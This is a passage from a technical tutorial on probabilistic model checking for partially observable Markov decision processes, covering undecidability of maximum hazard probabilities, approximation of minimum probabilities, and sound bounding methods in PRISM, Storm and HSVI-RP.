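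- Sum flips one coin for each letter of both blocks, and does this twice.

A side wins if at least one of its attempts gives only heads and neither of the other side's attempts does. The POMDP needs to store only one bit per attempt, which records whether every coin so far has come up heads.

If both blocks have three letters, all four attempts use six coins, so the sides are equally likely to win. If the blocks have three and seven letters, double's first attempt still uses six coins, but both of sum's attempts use ten. Double succeeds with probability about 1/64 and sum with probability about 2/1,024, so double is about eight times as likely to win.

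The POMDP also compares the two lengths modulo a fixed number p and sends the run to a dead end if the remainders differ. Unequal blocks that pass this test differ in length by at least p, so double is at least 2^(p − 1) times as likely to win as sum. *The unbounded power of randomness* (Lipton, 2009) describes a version where p is 1,000, so an error shifts the odds by a factor of about 2^1000.

A side scores a point when it wins every comparison in one copy of the run. This is rare, and the agent keeps writing copies until one side has q points. If double gets q points before sum gets any, the run goes to a dead end. Otherwise, it reaches the target.

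Let p = 4 and q = 2. If the machine halts, the agent can write the true run every time. Each point is then equally likely to go to either side, so the first two points both go to double with probability 1/4, and the agent reaches the target with probability 3/4. If the machine never halts, every finished copy contains an error, and each point goes to double with probability at least 8/9. The agent then reaches the target with probability at most 1 − (8/9)², or about 0.21. An algorithm that could distinguish Pmax above 2/3 from Pmax below 1/3 would therefore solve the halting problem.

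The proof relies on the agent not seeing the coins. If the agent could see that sum's coins had all come up heads so far, it could shorten the second block to make sum more likely to win.

### How sharply Pmax can jump

Fijalkow gives a shorter proof, based on a small POMDP that runs in rounds. At the start of each round, a fair coin flip places the agent on the left or the right, but the agent cannot observe which. It can then wait or check. Checking leads to the target from the left and to a dead end from the right. Waiting keeps the agent where it is with probability x on the left and 1 − x on the right, and otherwise ends the round. The agent cannot observe whether the round has ended, but if it has, checking starts the next one.

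If x = 0.5, waiting makes neither side more likely, and Pmax is 1/2. If x = 0.51, an agent still in the round after one wait is slightly more likely to be on the left. After 100 waits, the odds of being on the left are (0.51/0.49)^100, or about 55 to 1. An agent that always waits 100 times before checking reaches the target with probability about 0.98. Longer waits bring this probability as close to 1 as desired, so Pmax is 1. However, a round lasts through 100 waits with probability only about 3 · 10^−30, so the agent needs more than 10^29 rounds on average.

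The proof replaces each wait with a simulation of a second blind POMDP, and x becomes the probability that a chosen sequence of actions succeeds in that POMDP. No algorithm can decide whether some sequence succeeds with probability above 1/2. The combined POMDP has Pmax = 1 if such a sequence exists, however slightly its success probability exceeds 1/2, and Pmax ≤ 1/2 if not. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether Pmax = 1.

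### What a longer search can prove

For any number of steps n, an algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a hazard within n steps, because there are only finitely many histories of that length. These maxima never decrease as n grows, and they converge to Pmax from below. For example, a policy that eventually reaches the hazard with probability 0.3 does so with probability above 0.29 within some finite number of steps.

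If Pmax is greater than p, one of the n-step maxima will therefore exceed p, which refutes the safety claim that every policy stays at or below p. In the two-door example with unlimited readings, the claim P≤0.9 [F hazard] fails once the search allows five readings, which give a probability of 0.942.

If the claim is true, the search never reaches a point where it can stop. The maxima may remain at 0.2 for a thousand steps because Pmax is 0.2, or because a better policy needs more time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes the same result for planning problems, where an algorithm can eventually find a good enough plan if one exists but may run forever if none does.

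No other method can fill this gap for every POMDP. Suppose that some procedure could prove "Pmax is at most 2/3" whenever Pmax is below 1/3. Take a POMDP whose Pmax is either above 2/3 or below 1/3, and run the procedure on it while computing the n-step maxima. If Pmax is above 2/3, one of the maxima will eventually exceed 1/3. If Pmax is below 1/3, the procedure will eventually finish its proof. The two computations together would determine which case holds, which contradicts Condon and Lipton's result. Every sound procedure must therefore fail to prove some true safety claims, including some where Pmax is far below the claimed bound.

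Discounting replaces the query with an easier one, in which a reward received after n steps is multiplied by λ^n, for some λ below 1, so that distant rewards hardly count. Fijalkow and colleagues note that value iteration (repeatedly updating values one step further ahead) can approximate discounted values to any precision. The discounted value of reaching a target is a lower bound on Pmax and approaches it as λ approaches 1. But no algorithm can compute how close λ must be to 1 for a given precision, because we could then approximate Pmax.

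### Why Pmin is easier

Every policy, including any finite-state controller, gives an upper bound on Pmin and a lower bound on Pmax. Stopping a run after n steps can only lower the probability of having reached the target, so n-step optima are lower bounds on both. Both methods therefore approach Pmax from below. For Pmin, n-step minima give lower bounds and finite-state controllers give upper bounds. An algorithm can improve these two bounds until they are close enough, provided that they converge to the same number.

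Giro (2010), in *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, proves that the lower and upper bounds converge to Pmin for blind POMDPs. For the lower bounds, take for each n the sequence of n actions that minimizes the probability of reaching the target within n steps. Infinitely many of these sequences share a first action, infinitely many of those share a second action, and so on. The shared actions form an infinite sequence that attains Pmin, and the n-step minima converge to Pmin. For the upper bounds, it is enough to consider sequences that eventually repeat a loop of at most 2^|S| actions, where |S| is the number of states.

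Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to every POMDP. This is difficult because an agent can stay safe forever without ever being sure that it will. Suppose a robot stands on a floor that is either sound or cracked, with probability 1/2 each. The robot cannot tell which, and its only action is to stay. A sound floor never collapses, and a cracked floor collapses at each step with probability 1/2. After one, two and three steps without a collapse, the robot's belief that the floor is sound is 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. This belief never reaches 1, even though the floor is sound in half of all runs.

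For a chosen error ε, the algorithm deals with such runs in three steps:

1. Find each set of states from which a single policy avoids the hazard with certainty, whichever state in the set is the true one. There are finitely many sets, and this question is decidable for each.
2. When a belief assigns probability at least 1 − ε to such a set, stop the run and count it as safe. This lowers the minimum by at most ε.
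3. Explore all other beliefs to depth n. Counting the unfinished runs as safe gives a lower bound, and counting them as reaching the hazard gives an upper bound.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that every run now ends with probability 1, either at the hazard or at a belief where the algorithm stops, so the share of unfinished runs shrinks to zero as n grows and the bounds meet. In the floor example with ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops after three steps because 8/9 is more than 7/8. The floor has collapsed by then with probability 7/16, so the algorithm places Pmin, whose true value is 1/2, between 7/16 and 9/16.

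In the worst case, the search can take extremely long. From a belief where the algorithm has not stopped, the proof guarantees only that the run reaches the hazard within about 2^(|S|+1) steps with probability at least

β = (1 − ε) · min(ν, ε/|S|)^(2^(|S|+1))

where ν is the smallest positive transition probability. With five states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, β is about 2 · 10^−173.

Exact threshold questions about Pmin remain undecidable. If Pmin is exactly 0.3, the bounds can converge to 0.3 without ever settling whether Pmin is at least 0.3. For any other threshold, both bounds eventually fall on the same side of it, which answers the question.

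### Finite memory is enough for a safety threshold

A designer also needs a policy that can run on a real machine. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues state that if any policy stays safe with probability strictly above α, some finite-state controller does too. An algorithm can therefore list finite-state controllers and check them one by one, and it will eventually find one above α if any policy is.

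The proof follows the original policy for a fixed number of steps, then switches to a finite-memory policy that guarantees safety. It assumes that a run that stays safe forever will, with probability 1, reach a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety. This assumption fails in the floor example, where half of all runs are safe but the robot's belief never rules out the cracked floor.

The theorem still holds, because the method of Bertrand and colleagues can repair the proof. The original policy exceeds α by some margin, so the controller can accept a small risk and switch as soon as its belief assigns nearly all the probability to a set of states from which it can stay safe. With probability 1, every run that stays safe reaches such a belief.

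### Untrusted agents and safest agents

A practical question can fall on either side of this divide.

| Question | Number needed | What an algorithm can do for every POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| How likely could an untrusted agent make the hazard? | Pmax [F hazard] | Find ever worse agents, but not always prove an upper limit |
| How safe can the safest agent be? | Pmin [F hazard] | Approximate the answer to any precision |
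| How reliably can the best agent reach a goal? | Pmax [F goal] | Find ever better agents, but not always prove that none is better |
| How reliably does every agent reach a goal? | Pmin [F goal] | Approximate the answer to any precision |

Bounding an untrusted agent is therefore harder than finding the safest one. Giro's example of the last question is checking that a system sends a message with probability at least 0.8, whichever resources are available. The "agent" here is the environment, which makes resources available without seeing the system's state.

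Expected rewards can be as hard to approximate as reachability probabilities. The probability of reaching a target is a special case of an expected total reward, so no algorithm can approximate Rmax for every POMDP.

An algorithm can answer the first question if the untrusted agent will run for at most k steps. It can then compute Pmax [F≤k hazard] exactly, although this may take an exponential amount of computation. Without a time limit, PRISM and Storm can still compute sound upper bounds, which may be tight enough for a particular model. However, Fijalkow and colleagues point out that these bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true value.

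### Questions about certainty

Some questions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The simplest is whether an untrusted agent could ever reach the hazard. An agent that chooses randomly among its available actions follows every finite path in the model with positive probability, so Pmax is 0 exactly when no path leads from the initial state to the hazard. An ordinary graph search can check this, even in a very large model.

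It is harder to decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability exactly 1. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) notes that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs. Exponential time is enough to solve it, and some inputs require it. The algorithm needs to track only the support of the belief, not the probabilities. A POMDP with 10 states has at most 1,023 supports, but one with 30 states can have more than a billion.

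This question differs from whether Pmax = 1, which is undecidable, because Pmax can be 1 without any policy attaining it.

Van der Vegt and colleagues study an easier class of models, multi-environment MDPs, in which the agent sees the current state but does not know which of several MDPs it is in. When someone guesses a fixed password, for instance, each possible password corresponds to one MDP. Once the agent has ruled out an MDP, it can ignore that MDP from then on, whereas in general POMDPs a state that was ruled out can become possible again. Because of this difference, deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs, compared with EXPTIME-complete for general POMDPs. The policy may still need memory exponential in the number of MDPs.

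For tasks that never end, such as "from some time onwards, always a", even the question of whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 is undecidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) attributes this to policies with infinite memory. The question becomes decidable if the agent must use finite memory.

### Controllers with a fixed number of nodes

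Restricting the agent to finite memory does not make Pmax computable unless the number of controller nodes has a fixed limit. The agent in Condon and Lipton's construction only has to repeat one finite text, so the proof also applies to finite-state controllers.

There are finitely many deterministic controllers with k nodes, and an algorithm can check each of them exactly. A controller picks an action and a next node for each pair of a node and an observation. With 3 actions and 4 observations, there are (3 · 2)^8 = 1,679,616 controllers with two nodes and (3 · 3)^12, or about 282 billion, with three.

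Problems of this kind are often NP-hard, so all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) rule out whole groups of controllers at once instead of checking each one separately. Asadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a small amount of memory can bring the probability of reaching a target arbitrarily close to 1.

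Such a search covers only controllers of the chosen size, so its result does not bound the probabilities or rewards of an untrusted agent that may have more memory.

### POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state

Another approach is to restrict the model instead of the policy. In a revealing POMDP, each time the agent enters a state, there is a positive probability that it receives an observation that identifies that state. It may instead receive an observation that leaves it uncertain.

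*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm can approximate Pmax for these models in exponential time. The proof gives a computable limit on how many steps the algorithm has to search. At every belief, at least one action preserves the best achievable probability of reaching the target. An agent that chooses randomly among such actions has at least a known probability of learning, within a known number of steps, either that it has reached the target or that it no longer can. The probability that it has learned neither therefore shrinks at a known rate as the run gets longer, so a finite search comes close to Pmax.

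In these models, if policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1. If each reading in the two-door example also had a 1% chance of revealing the hazard's side, an agent trying to meet the hazard could keep taking readings until this happened and then open the door on that side, so it would succeed with probability 1.

The approach also works for rewards averaged over an infinite run. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average in a revealing POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the problem is EXPTIME-hard for every fixed error below 1/2. The paper's practical example is a set of sensors that report either the exact value or nothing. A sensor that sometimes reports a wrong value, like the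 one in the original two-door example, does not make a POMDP revealing.

### POMDPs in which the agent never loses track

Fijalkow and colleagues introduce posterior-deterministic POMDPs, a class that does include the two-door example. A POMDP is in this class if the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. An agent that knows the current state will therefore know every later state, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. The initial state may be unknown, and observations may be noisy.

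The class includes multi-environment MDPs that have a probability for each environment, and the version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door. Condon and Lipton's construction is not in the class because its hidden coins keep creating new uncertainty.

For every posterior-deterministic POMDP, the algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues approximates Pmax to any chosen precision. It explores a tree of beliefs while maintaining a lower and an upper bound, and it drops states with very small probabilities from the beliefs. The main difficulty is that an agent can keep gathering information forever, which would make the tree infinite. The algorithm therefore looks for support end components, which are sets of belief supports that the agent can stay within forever. There are two cases:

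- If observations within the component can distinguish some of the possible states, the agent can learn which group contains the true state, with as much confidence as it likes. The algorithm splits the belief into these groups and continues with each one separately.
- If observations cannot distinguish the states, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs within the component. The algorithm then considers the ways of leaving it.

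The two-door example with unlimited readings illustrates the first case. The agent can become almost certain of the hazard's side, so the algorithm splits the belief (0.5, 0.5) into "left" and "right". An agent that knows the side can meet the hazard with probability 1, so the algorithm correctly gives a Pmax of 1. Without a sensor, the second case applies. Waiting leaves the belief at (0.5, 0.5), so the algorithm considers only opening a door from that belief, and Pmax is 0.5. Splitting the belief in this case would wrongly give 1.

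## Bounds that hold for every policy

Any single policy gives a lower bound on Pmax, but an upper bound must hold for every policy. Tools obtain upper bounds by replacing the POMDP with an easier model in which the agent has extra information, and then solving that model. The agent can ignore the extra information, so the maximum in the easier model is at least Pmax. The methods below differ mainly in how much information they add and where they add it.

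Volk and colleagues explain that Storm's programming interface has no ordinary model-checking call for POMDPs, so the user explores part of the belief MDP instead.

### Letting the agent see the state

The easiest bounds to compute come from assuming that the agent can see the full state. Every observation-based policy is also a policy of the underlying MDP, which has further policies that react to the hidden state. The MDP's maximum is therefore an upper bound on Pmax, and its minimum is a lower bound on Pmin. Both take polynomial time to compute.

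For McCallum's eleven-square maze from the first section, this proof gives a bound close to the true minimum. The robot starts in one of ten squares, and the shortest routes from them to the goal total 39 moves, so no policy can average fewer than 3.9. A robot that senses only the adjacent walls needs 43 moves in total, so its best average is 4.3. It makes two extra moves when it starts directly above the goal and goes north to find out where it is, and two more when it starts in one of two identical squares in the top row and guesses the wrong direction.

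Assuming that the agent sees the full state gives a loose bound when the problem is hard only because information is hidden. In the two-door example, an agent that sees the hazard can always reach it, so the bound on Pmax is 1 however few readings the real agent gets. Bork and colleagues give a nine-state example where this bound is also 1, although no observation-based policy reaches the bad state with probability 0.7 or more.

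A tighter bound reveals the state with a delay. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, illustrate this with a guessing game. The agent is in state x or y, with probability 1/2 each, and wins if it guesses which. It can also wait, which switches the state with probability 0.2 and gives no information. Waiting is useless, so the agent's best chance is 0.5. Krale and colleagues discount future rewards, but the bounds are easiest to compare as the discount disappears:

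- If the agent sees its current state after waiting, it always guesses correctly, and the bound is 1.
- If it sees each state one step late, the state has stayed the same since then with probability 0.8, and this is the bound.
- If it sees each state two steps late, the state is the same as before with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The two-step bound is provably sound and never looser than the one-step bound. It takes more computation because it needs a value for every belief that the agent could have one step after knowing the state, and longer delays take much more still. A delay tightens the bound only if the hidden state changes. In the two-door example the hazard never moves, so an agent that learns where the hazard was two steps ago knows where it is now, and both delayed bounds are still 1 with three readings.

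### Why the value is convex in the belief

Better bounds use the shape of the value function V, which gives the maximum probability of reaching the target from each belief. Suppose that an agent in the two-door example is trying to meet the hazard. It assigns probability p to the left side and has one reading to go. Three plans are worth considering:

- open the left door whatever the reading, which succeeds with probability p;
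- open the right door whatever the reading, which succeeds with probability 1 − p;
- open the door that the reading indicates, which succeeds with probability 0.8.

The value is the best of the three:

V(p) = max(p, 1 − p, 0.8)

Its graph is flat at 0.8 between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, and rises in a straight line to 1 on either side.

The same construction works in every POMDP. Fix what the agent will do from now on, as a function of its future observations. If this plan succeeds with probability x(s) from state s, it succeeds from belief b with probability Σ b(s) · x(s), which is linear in b. The value is the largest of these linear functions, or their supremum, so its graph can only bend upwards. Functions of this kind are called convex, which means that for any beliefs b₁ and b₂ and any λ between 0 and 1,

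V(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≤ λV(b₁) + (1 − λ)V(b₂)

Bork and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of steps left. The value with n steps left is a maximum of weighted sums of values with n − 1 steps left. Weighted sums, maxima and limits of convex functions are all convex, so V is convex.

We can also interpret the inequality in terms of information. Suppose a biased coin decides whether the hidden state comes from b₁ or b₂. An agent that sees the coin achieves the average on the right-hand side, while one that does not see it holds the mixed belief on the left-hand side and cannot do better than that average.

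For Pmin and Rmin, the value is the smallest of many linear functions, so its graph bends downwards and the inequality is reversed.

### Interpolating between a few beliefs

Convexity turns bounds at a few beliefs into bounds at all the beliefs between them. Suppose that b is a weighted average of beliefs b₁, …, bₖ, with weights w₁, …, wₖ, and that U(bᵢ) is an upper bound on V(bᵢ). Then

V(b) ≤ Σ wᵢ · V(bᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ · U(bᵢ)

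In the two-door example with one reading to go, the beliefs p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 have values 1, 0.8 and 1. The belief p = 0.8 equals 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1, so its value is at most 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.92. Its true value is 0.8.

The chosen beliefs must include the corners, where the agent is certain of the state, because no average of other beliefs can produce a corner. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) makes this point and adds that some other ways of filling the gaps, such as copying the value of the nearest belief, do not guarantee a bound. For example, with no readings left, an agent with p = 0.7 meets the hazard with probability 0.7, but copying the value from the nearest of the three beliefs, p = 0.5, gives only 0.5.

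Interpolation also produces a finite model. Whenever an action would lead to a belief b outside the chosen set, the tool sends the agent to one of the chosen beliefs bᵢ instead, with probability wᵢ. In the example, an agent that should have p = 0.8 becomes certain of the left side with probability 0.6 and returns to even odds with probability 0.4. This is like giving the agent a hint about the state, where the beliefs the hint can produce average to b. Full observability is the extreme case, in which only the corners are available and every hint reveals the state.

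### The uniform grid

Norman and colleagues built this method into PRISM, using a grid that Lovejoy introduced in 1991. For a whole number M, called the resolution, the grid contains every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M. PRISM then works in four steps:

1. It reduces the query to reaching a target, or to the expected reward until a target, if necessary by changing the model.
2. It computes a value for every grid belief by value iteration, interpolating wherever an action leads off the grid. This gives the bound that covers all policies.
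3. It follows the best actions it has found through the belief MDP, which gives a finite-memory policy, and computes that policy's exact value. This gives the other end of the interval.
4. If the interval does not settle the claim, it increases M and repeats steps 2 and 3.

Interpolation requires a rule for choosing neighbours. Triangulation divides the belief space into small cells with grid beliefs at their corners, and each belief is interpolated from the corners of its own cell. With three hidden states and M = 2, the belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) lies in the cell with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). Only the second corner gives the second state any probability, so its weight is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Similarly, the third corner's weight is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the first corner gets the remaining 0.2. Finding the cell and the weights is fast, which is the main advantage of a uniform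 grid.

In the two-door example, the grid gives the following upper bounds on Pmax [F hazard]:

| Readings | True Pmax | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.912 |

For M = 2, each reading moves the agent from even odds to certainty with probability 0.6. The agent is still at even odds after two of the three readings with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and the last reading then gives it a 0.8 chance of success. The bound is therefore 0.84 + 0.16 · 0.8 = 0.968.

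The first row shows that a finer grid can give a worse bound, as Norman and colleagues warn. The belief (1/2, 1/2) is on the grid for M = 2 but not for M = 3, where the tool has to interpolate between 1/3 and 2/3. A resolution can also give an unusually good bound by chance. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that M = 3 did so on one grid-world model.

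The main drawback is the size of the grid. If n states share an observation, the grid has (M + n − 1)! / (M! (n − 1)!) beliefs for that observation. For six states, this is 21 beliefs when M = 2 and 462 when M = 6. For twenty states, it is 177,100 when M = 6.

### The maze, and which end of the interval covers all policies

For the eleven-square maze, PRISM needs only M = 2 and 19 grid beliefs to return the interval [4.300, 4.300]. Norman and colleagues then lengthen each of the three corridors by one square, which gives a POMDP with 14 states. The query is again Rmin, the minimum expected number of moves:

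| M | Grid beliefs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | ∞ |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

Here the lower bound holds for every policy. It comes from the abstraction, in which the robot gets hints and so needs fewer moves than it really would. For M = 2, it proves that every policy needs at least 4.3846 moves on average. The upper bound describes only the policy PRISM extracted. It is infinite for M = 2 because in some runs that policy never reaches the goal, which counts as infinitely many moves.

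For Pmin and Rmin, the lower end of the interval bounds the value of every policy, and for Pmax and Rmax the upper end does. The other end is a value that some policy achieves. In the larger maze, PRISM found a policy with the optimal value from M = 3 onwards, and the remaining work went into proving that no policy is better.

The figure 5.3077 is exact for the model as Norman and colleagues wrote it, but Bork and colleagues report a modelling error in the original maze. In their version, Rmin is 5.69, compared with 5.08 under full observability. Counting moves by hand gives the same values. If the robot goes north whenever it starts in a corridor, its routes from the 13 possible starting squares total 74 moves, and 74/13 is 5.69. Under full observability, the routes total 66 moves, and 66/13 is 5.08.

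### Why a finer grid may never reach Pmax

Norman and colleagues point out that nobody can bound the grid's error in advance, but they guarantee that the bounds converge as M grows if rewards are non-negative and the total reward is always finite. They also apply this guarantee to reachability by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

For Pmax, this guarantee cannot hold in every POMDP, because no algorithm can approximate Pmax for all of them. The game of rounds from the previous section illustrates the failure. In the version with x = 0.5, each wait ends the round with probability 1/2 on either side, and Pmax is 1/2. Checking leads to the target from the left, to a dead end from the right, and to a new round if the old one is over. Suppose the agent can recognise the target and the dead end.

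After many waits, the agent believes that the round is almost certainly over, with an equal, tiny probability ε of being on each side. On a grid with resolution M, this belief lies between three others:

- the round is certainly over;
- the agent is on the left with probability 1/M, and otherwise the round is over;
- the agent is on the right with probability 1/M, and otherwise the round is over.

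The abstraction moves the agent to one of these at random. In the second case, the agent can check without risking the dead end, and it reaches the target with probability 1/M. In the third case, it waits until a later hint makes it certain that the round is over, then checks to start a new one. It can play any number of rounds without reaching the dead end, so it eventually reaches the target. A finer grid makes each hint less valuable, but the agent can collect as many hints as it needs, so the grid's upper bound is 1 for every M, although Pmax is 1/2.

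This trick is less useful when every step has a cost. Fijalkow and colleagues cite Goal-HSVI, a search algorithm guaranteed to converge on the minimum expected cost of reaching a goal when all costs are positive. For long-run average costs, *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (Yu, 2012) computes lower bounds from finitely many beliefs and proves convergence when the optimal average cost is the same from every starting belief and a related function, the optimal differential cost, is continuous.

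### Adding beliefs as the search reaches them

A uniform grid includes many beliefs that the agent could never have, and it uses the same resolution for every observation. Bork and colleagues build the abstraction outwards from the initial belief, so it contains only the grid beliefs that the search encounters, and they give each observation its own resolution. Their method is part of Storm.

The neighbourhood of a belief b is the set of beliefs used to approximate it. The only requirement is that b is a weighted average of these neighbours, so they need not come from a uniform grid. In one example from the paper, b assigns 1/2 to state s₀, 1/6 to s₅ and 1/3 to s₆. The neighbours are certainty of s₀, certainty of s₅, and a belief z that assigns 1/4 to s₅ and 3/4 to s₆. Only z assigns any probability to s₆, so its weight is (1/3) / (3/4) = 4/9. It therefore contributes 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9 to the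 probability of s₅, and certainty of s₅ gets the remaining 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18. Certainty of s₀ gets 1/2, and the three weights add up to 1.

The search cannot follow every belief, so it cuts some off and assigns them a value from the fully observable MDP:

V(b) ≤ Σ b(s) · (maximum probability of reaching the target from s under full sight)

Suppose a belief assigns 0.7 to a state with a full-sight value of 0.4, and 0.3 to a state with a full-sight value of 0.1. The belief's value is at most 0.7 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.31. Storm then adds a transition from this belief to the bad state with probability 0.31 and to a harmless dead end with probability 0.69. The calculation assumes full sight only from the cut-off onwards, so the bound at the initial belief can be much tighter than the plain MDP bound.

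The whole method is a loop:

1. Start with a coarse grid, by default with resolution 3 for every observation.
2. Explore beliefs breadth-first from the initial belief, replacing beliefs off the grid by their neighbours.
3. At each belief, decide whether to explore its successors or cut it off.
4. Solve the resulting finite MDP, which gives an upper bound on Pmax.
5. If the bound is still above the threshold in the claim, refine the abstraction and return to step 2.

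The user can stop after any round and keep the latest bound, because each round's abstraction is sound.

Step 3 treats a belief as worth exploring if its upper and lower bounds are far apart and a nearly optimal policy from the previous round would reach it. The threshold for the relative gap between the bounds starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a factor of four each round, so later rounds cut off fewer beliefs.

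Refinement concentrates on observations whose beliefs are far from their neighbours. Storm gives a belief with n possible states the score (n · w − 1) / (n − 1), where w is its largest neighbour weight. The score is 1 for a belief on the grid and 0 for a belief with n equally weighted neighbours. In the two-door example, the belief p = 0.8 scores 0.2 for M = 2 and 0.6 for M = 4. Storm doubles the resolution of the observations with the lowest scores. It can then rewire the abstraction by recomputing the neighbours of beliefs it has already explored.

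Step 4 needs care even though the MDP is finite, because ordinary value iteration approaches the maximum from below. If it stops early, its result may be lower than the abstraction's true maximum and so may not be an upper bound on Pmax. Storm therefore uses the method from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), which slightly raises the result of value iteration and checks whether the new number is an upper bound.

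Bork and colleagues prove that every abstraction gives a sound bound, but not that the bounds converge to Pmax. Refinement does reach the exact value if the abstraction represents every belief that matters under an optimal policy, which happened on some of their models. In the game of rounds, the bound stays at 1 because each refinement produces another grid with a finite resolution.

### Searching from both sides

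Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, present HSVI-RP, which adapts HSVI2, an algorithm for discounted rewards. HSVI-RP keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value of each belief, and uses the gap between them to decide where to search next instead of relying on a fixed grid.

If the best policy needs 100 steps to reach the target, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces its value by more than 99%. An upper bound on the discounted value could therefore be far below Pmax, and using it to certify safety would be a mistake.

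HSVI-RP begins with the full-sight values as upper bounds at the corners. The initial lower bounds come from blind policies, which choose actions without looking at the observations. The algorithm then runs a series of trials. Each trial is a single path through the belief MDP:

1. At each belief, consider the actions whose upper bounds are close to the highest one, and favour those that earlier trials have seldom tried.
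2. Among the observations that could follow, favour those that are likely, lead to a large gap between U and L, and have had few visits.
3. Stop when the gap is small compared with the gap at the initial belief, or when the path reaches a depth limit. The limit rises when the bounds stop improving.
4. Update L and U at the beliefs on the path, using the values of their successors.

The search favors actions with high upper bounds because those bounds prevent a proof. If an action looks good only because it has not been explored, exploring it will lower its bound. The algorithm stores the beliefs it has bounded and, because the value function is convex, can obtain U at any other belief by interpolating between them. Lowering U at one belief can therefore also lower it at nearby beliefs. Unlike the points of a grid, the stored beliefs accumulate where the search has been.

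### How loops freeze an upper bound

The update in step 4 averages each action's value over the possible observations and sets U at the belief to the highest average. When the agent can return to an earlier belief, these updates can stop improving U before it reaches the true value.

Suppose that the agent can move between beliefs A and B as often as it likes, and can also move from B to a third belief, C. The only way to the target is through C. All three upper bounds start at 1, and further search lowers U(C) to 0.6. The updates for the other two are

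U(A) = U(B)
U(B) = max(U(A), U(C)) = max(1, 0.6) = 1

The bounds at A and B never fall because each keeps its value of 1 as long as the other has it, even though an agent that moves between them forever never reaches the target. Any common value from 0.6 to 1 satisfies both equations, and the correct one is the smallest, 0.6. With discounting, each trip around the loop would shrink the value, so the problem would not arise. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) traces the same failure to end components and shows that it occurs even in a Markov chain, where the agent has no choices.

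Loops can also trap the search. Every action inside the loop has an upper bound of 1, so an algorithm that always follows the highest bound may repeat the loop forever. HSVI-RP avoids beliefs it has already visited in the same trial, and detects when different histories lead to the same belief.

To free the upper bounds, HSVI-RP periodically restarts them from below. In the experiments of Ho and colleagues, it did so after every ten trials:

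1. Keep the upper bounds at the frontier, which consists of the beliefs that the search has reached but not yet expanded.
2. Reset U at all other beliefs to their lower bounds.
3. Run value iteration on the explored part of the belief MDP until the values converge.

If C is on the frontier and the lower bounds at A and B are 0, value iteration first raises U(B) to max(0, 0.6) = 0.6 and then U(A) to 0.6. Both values stay there because the loop no longer contains a 1. They are still upper bounds on the true values. Each is the highest success probability the agent could achieve if it succeeded from each frontier belief with a probability equal to that belief's upper bound.

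This argument requires value iteration to converge fully, because during the restart the values approach the new upper bounds from below and are too low until they converge. Suppose the only action at some belief returns to it with probability 0.9999999 and otherwise leads to a frontier belief with U = 0.6. The correct bound is 0.6, but the first step raises the value from 0 to only 0.00000006. A program that stops when the values change by less than 0.000001 would stop there. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) discusses this problem for games, which include MDPs as a special case. Its only general guarantee for value iteration from below requires a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the number of states. A strictly sound implementation of HSVI-RP therefore needs a solver that certifies its result, such as the one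 in Storm.

Ho and colleagues prove that both bounds are sound at every stage. They prove convergence only for L, assuming that some optimal policy needs only finite memory and that the algorithm considers every action in step 1. Their experiments use a narrower choice of actions, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

They leave the general convergence of U to future work. Convergence can be guaranteed for some POMDPs, such as those with a finite belief MDP. In their experiments, U converged quickly on some problems and not at all on others. In the game of rounds, U stays at 1, as the grid's bound does, because an agent that could observe the full state could reach the target with probability 1 from any state. Every frontier belief therefore has an upper bound of 1, and the actual agent can reach the frontier safely by waiting.

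## Bounds obtained by finding a policy

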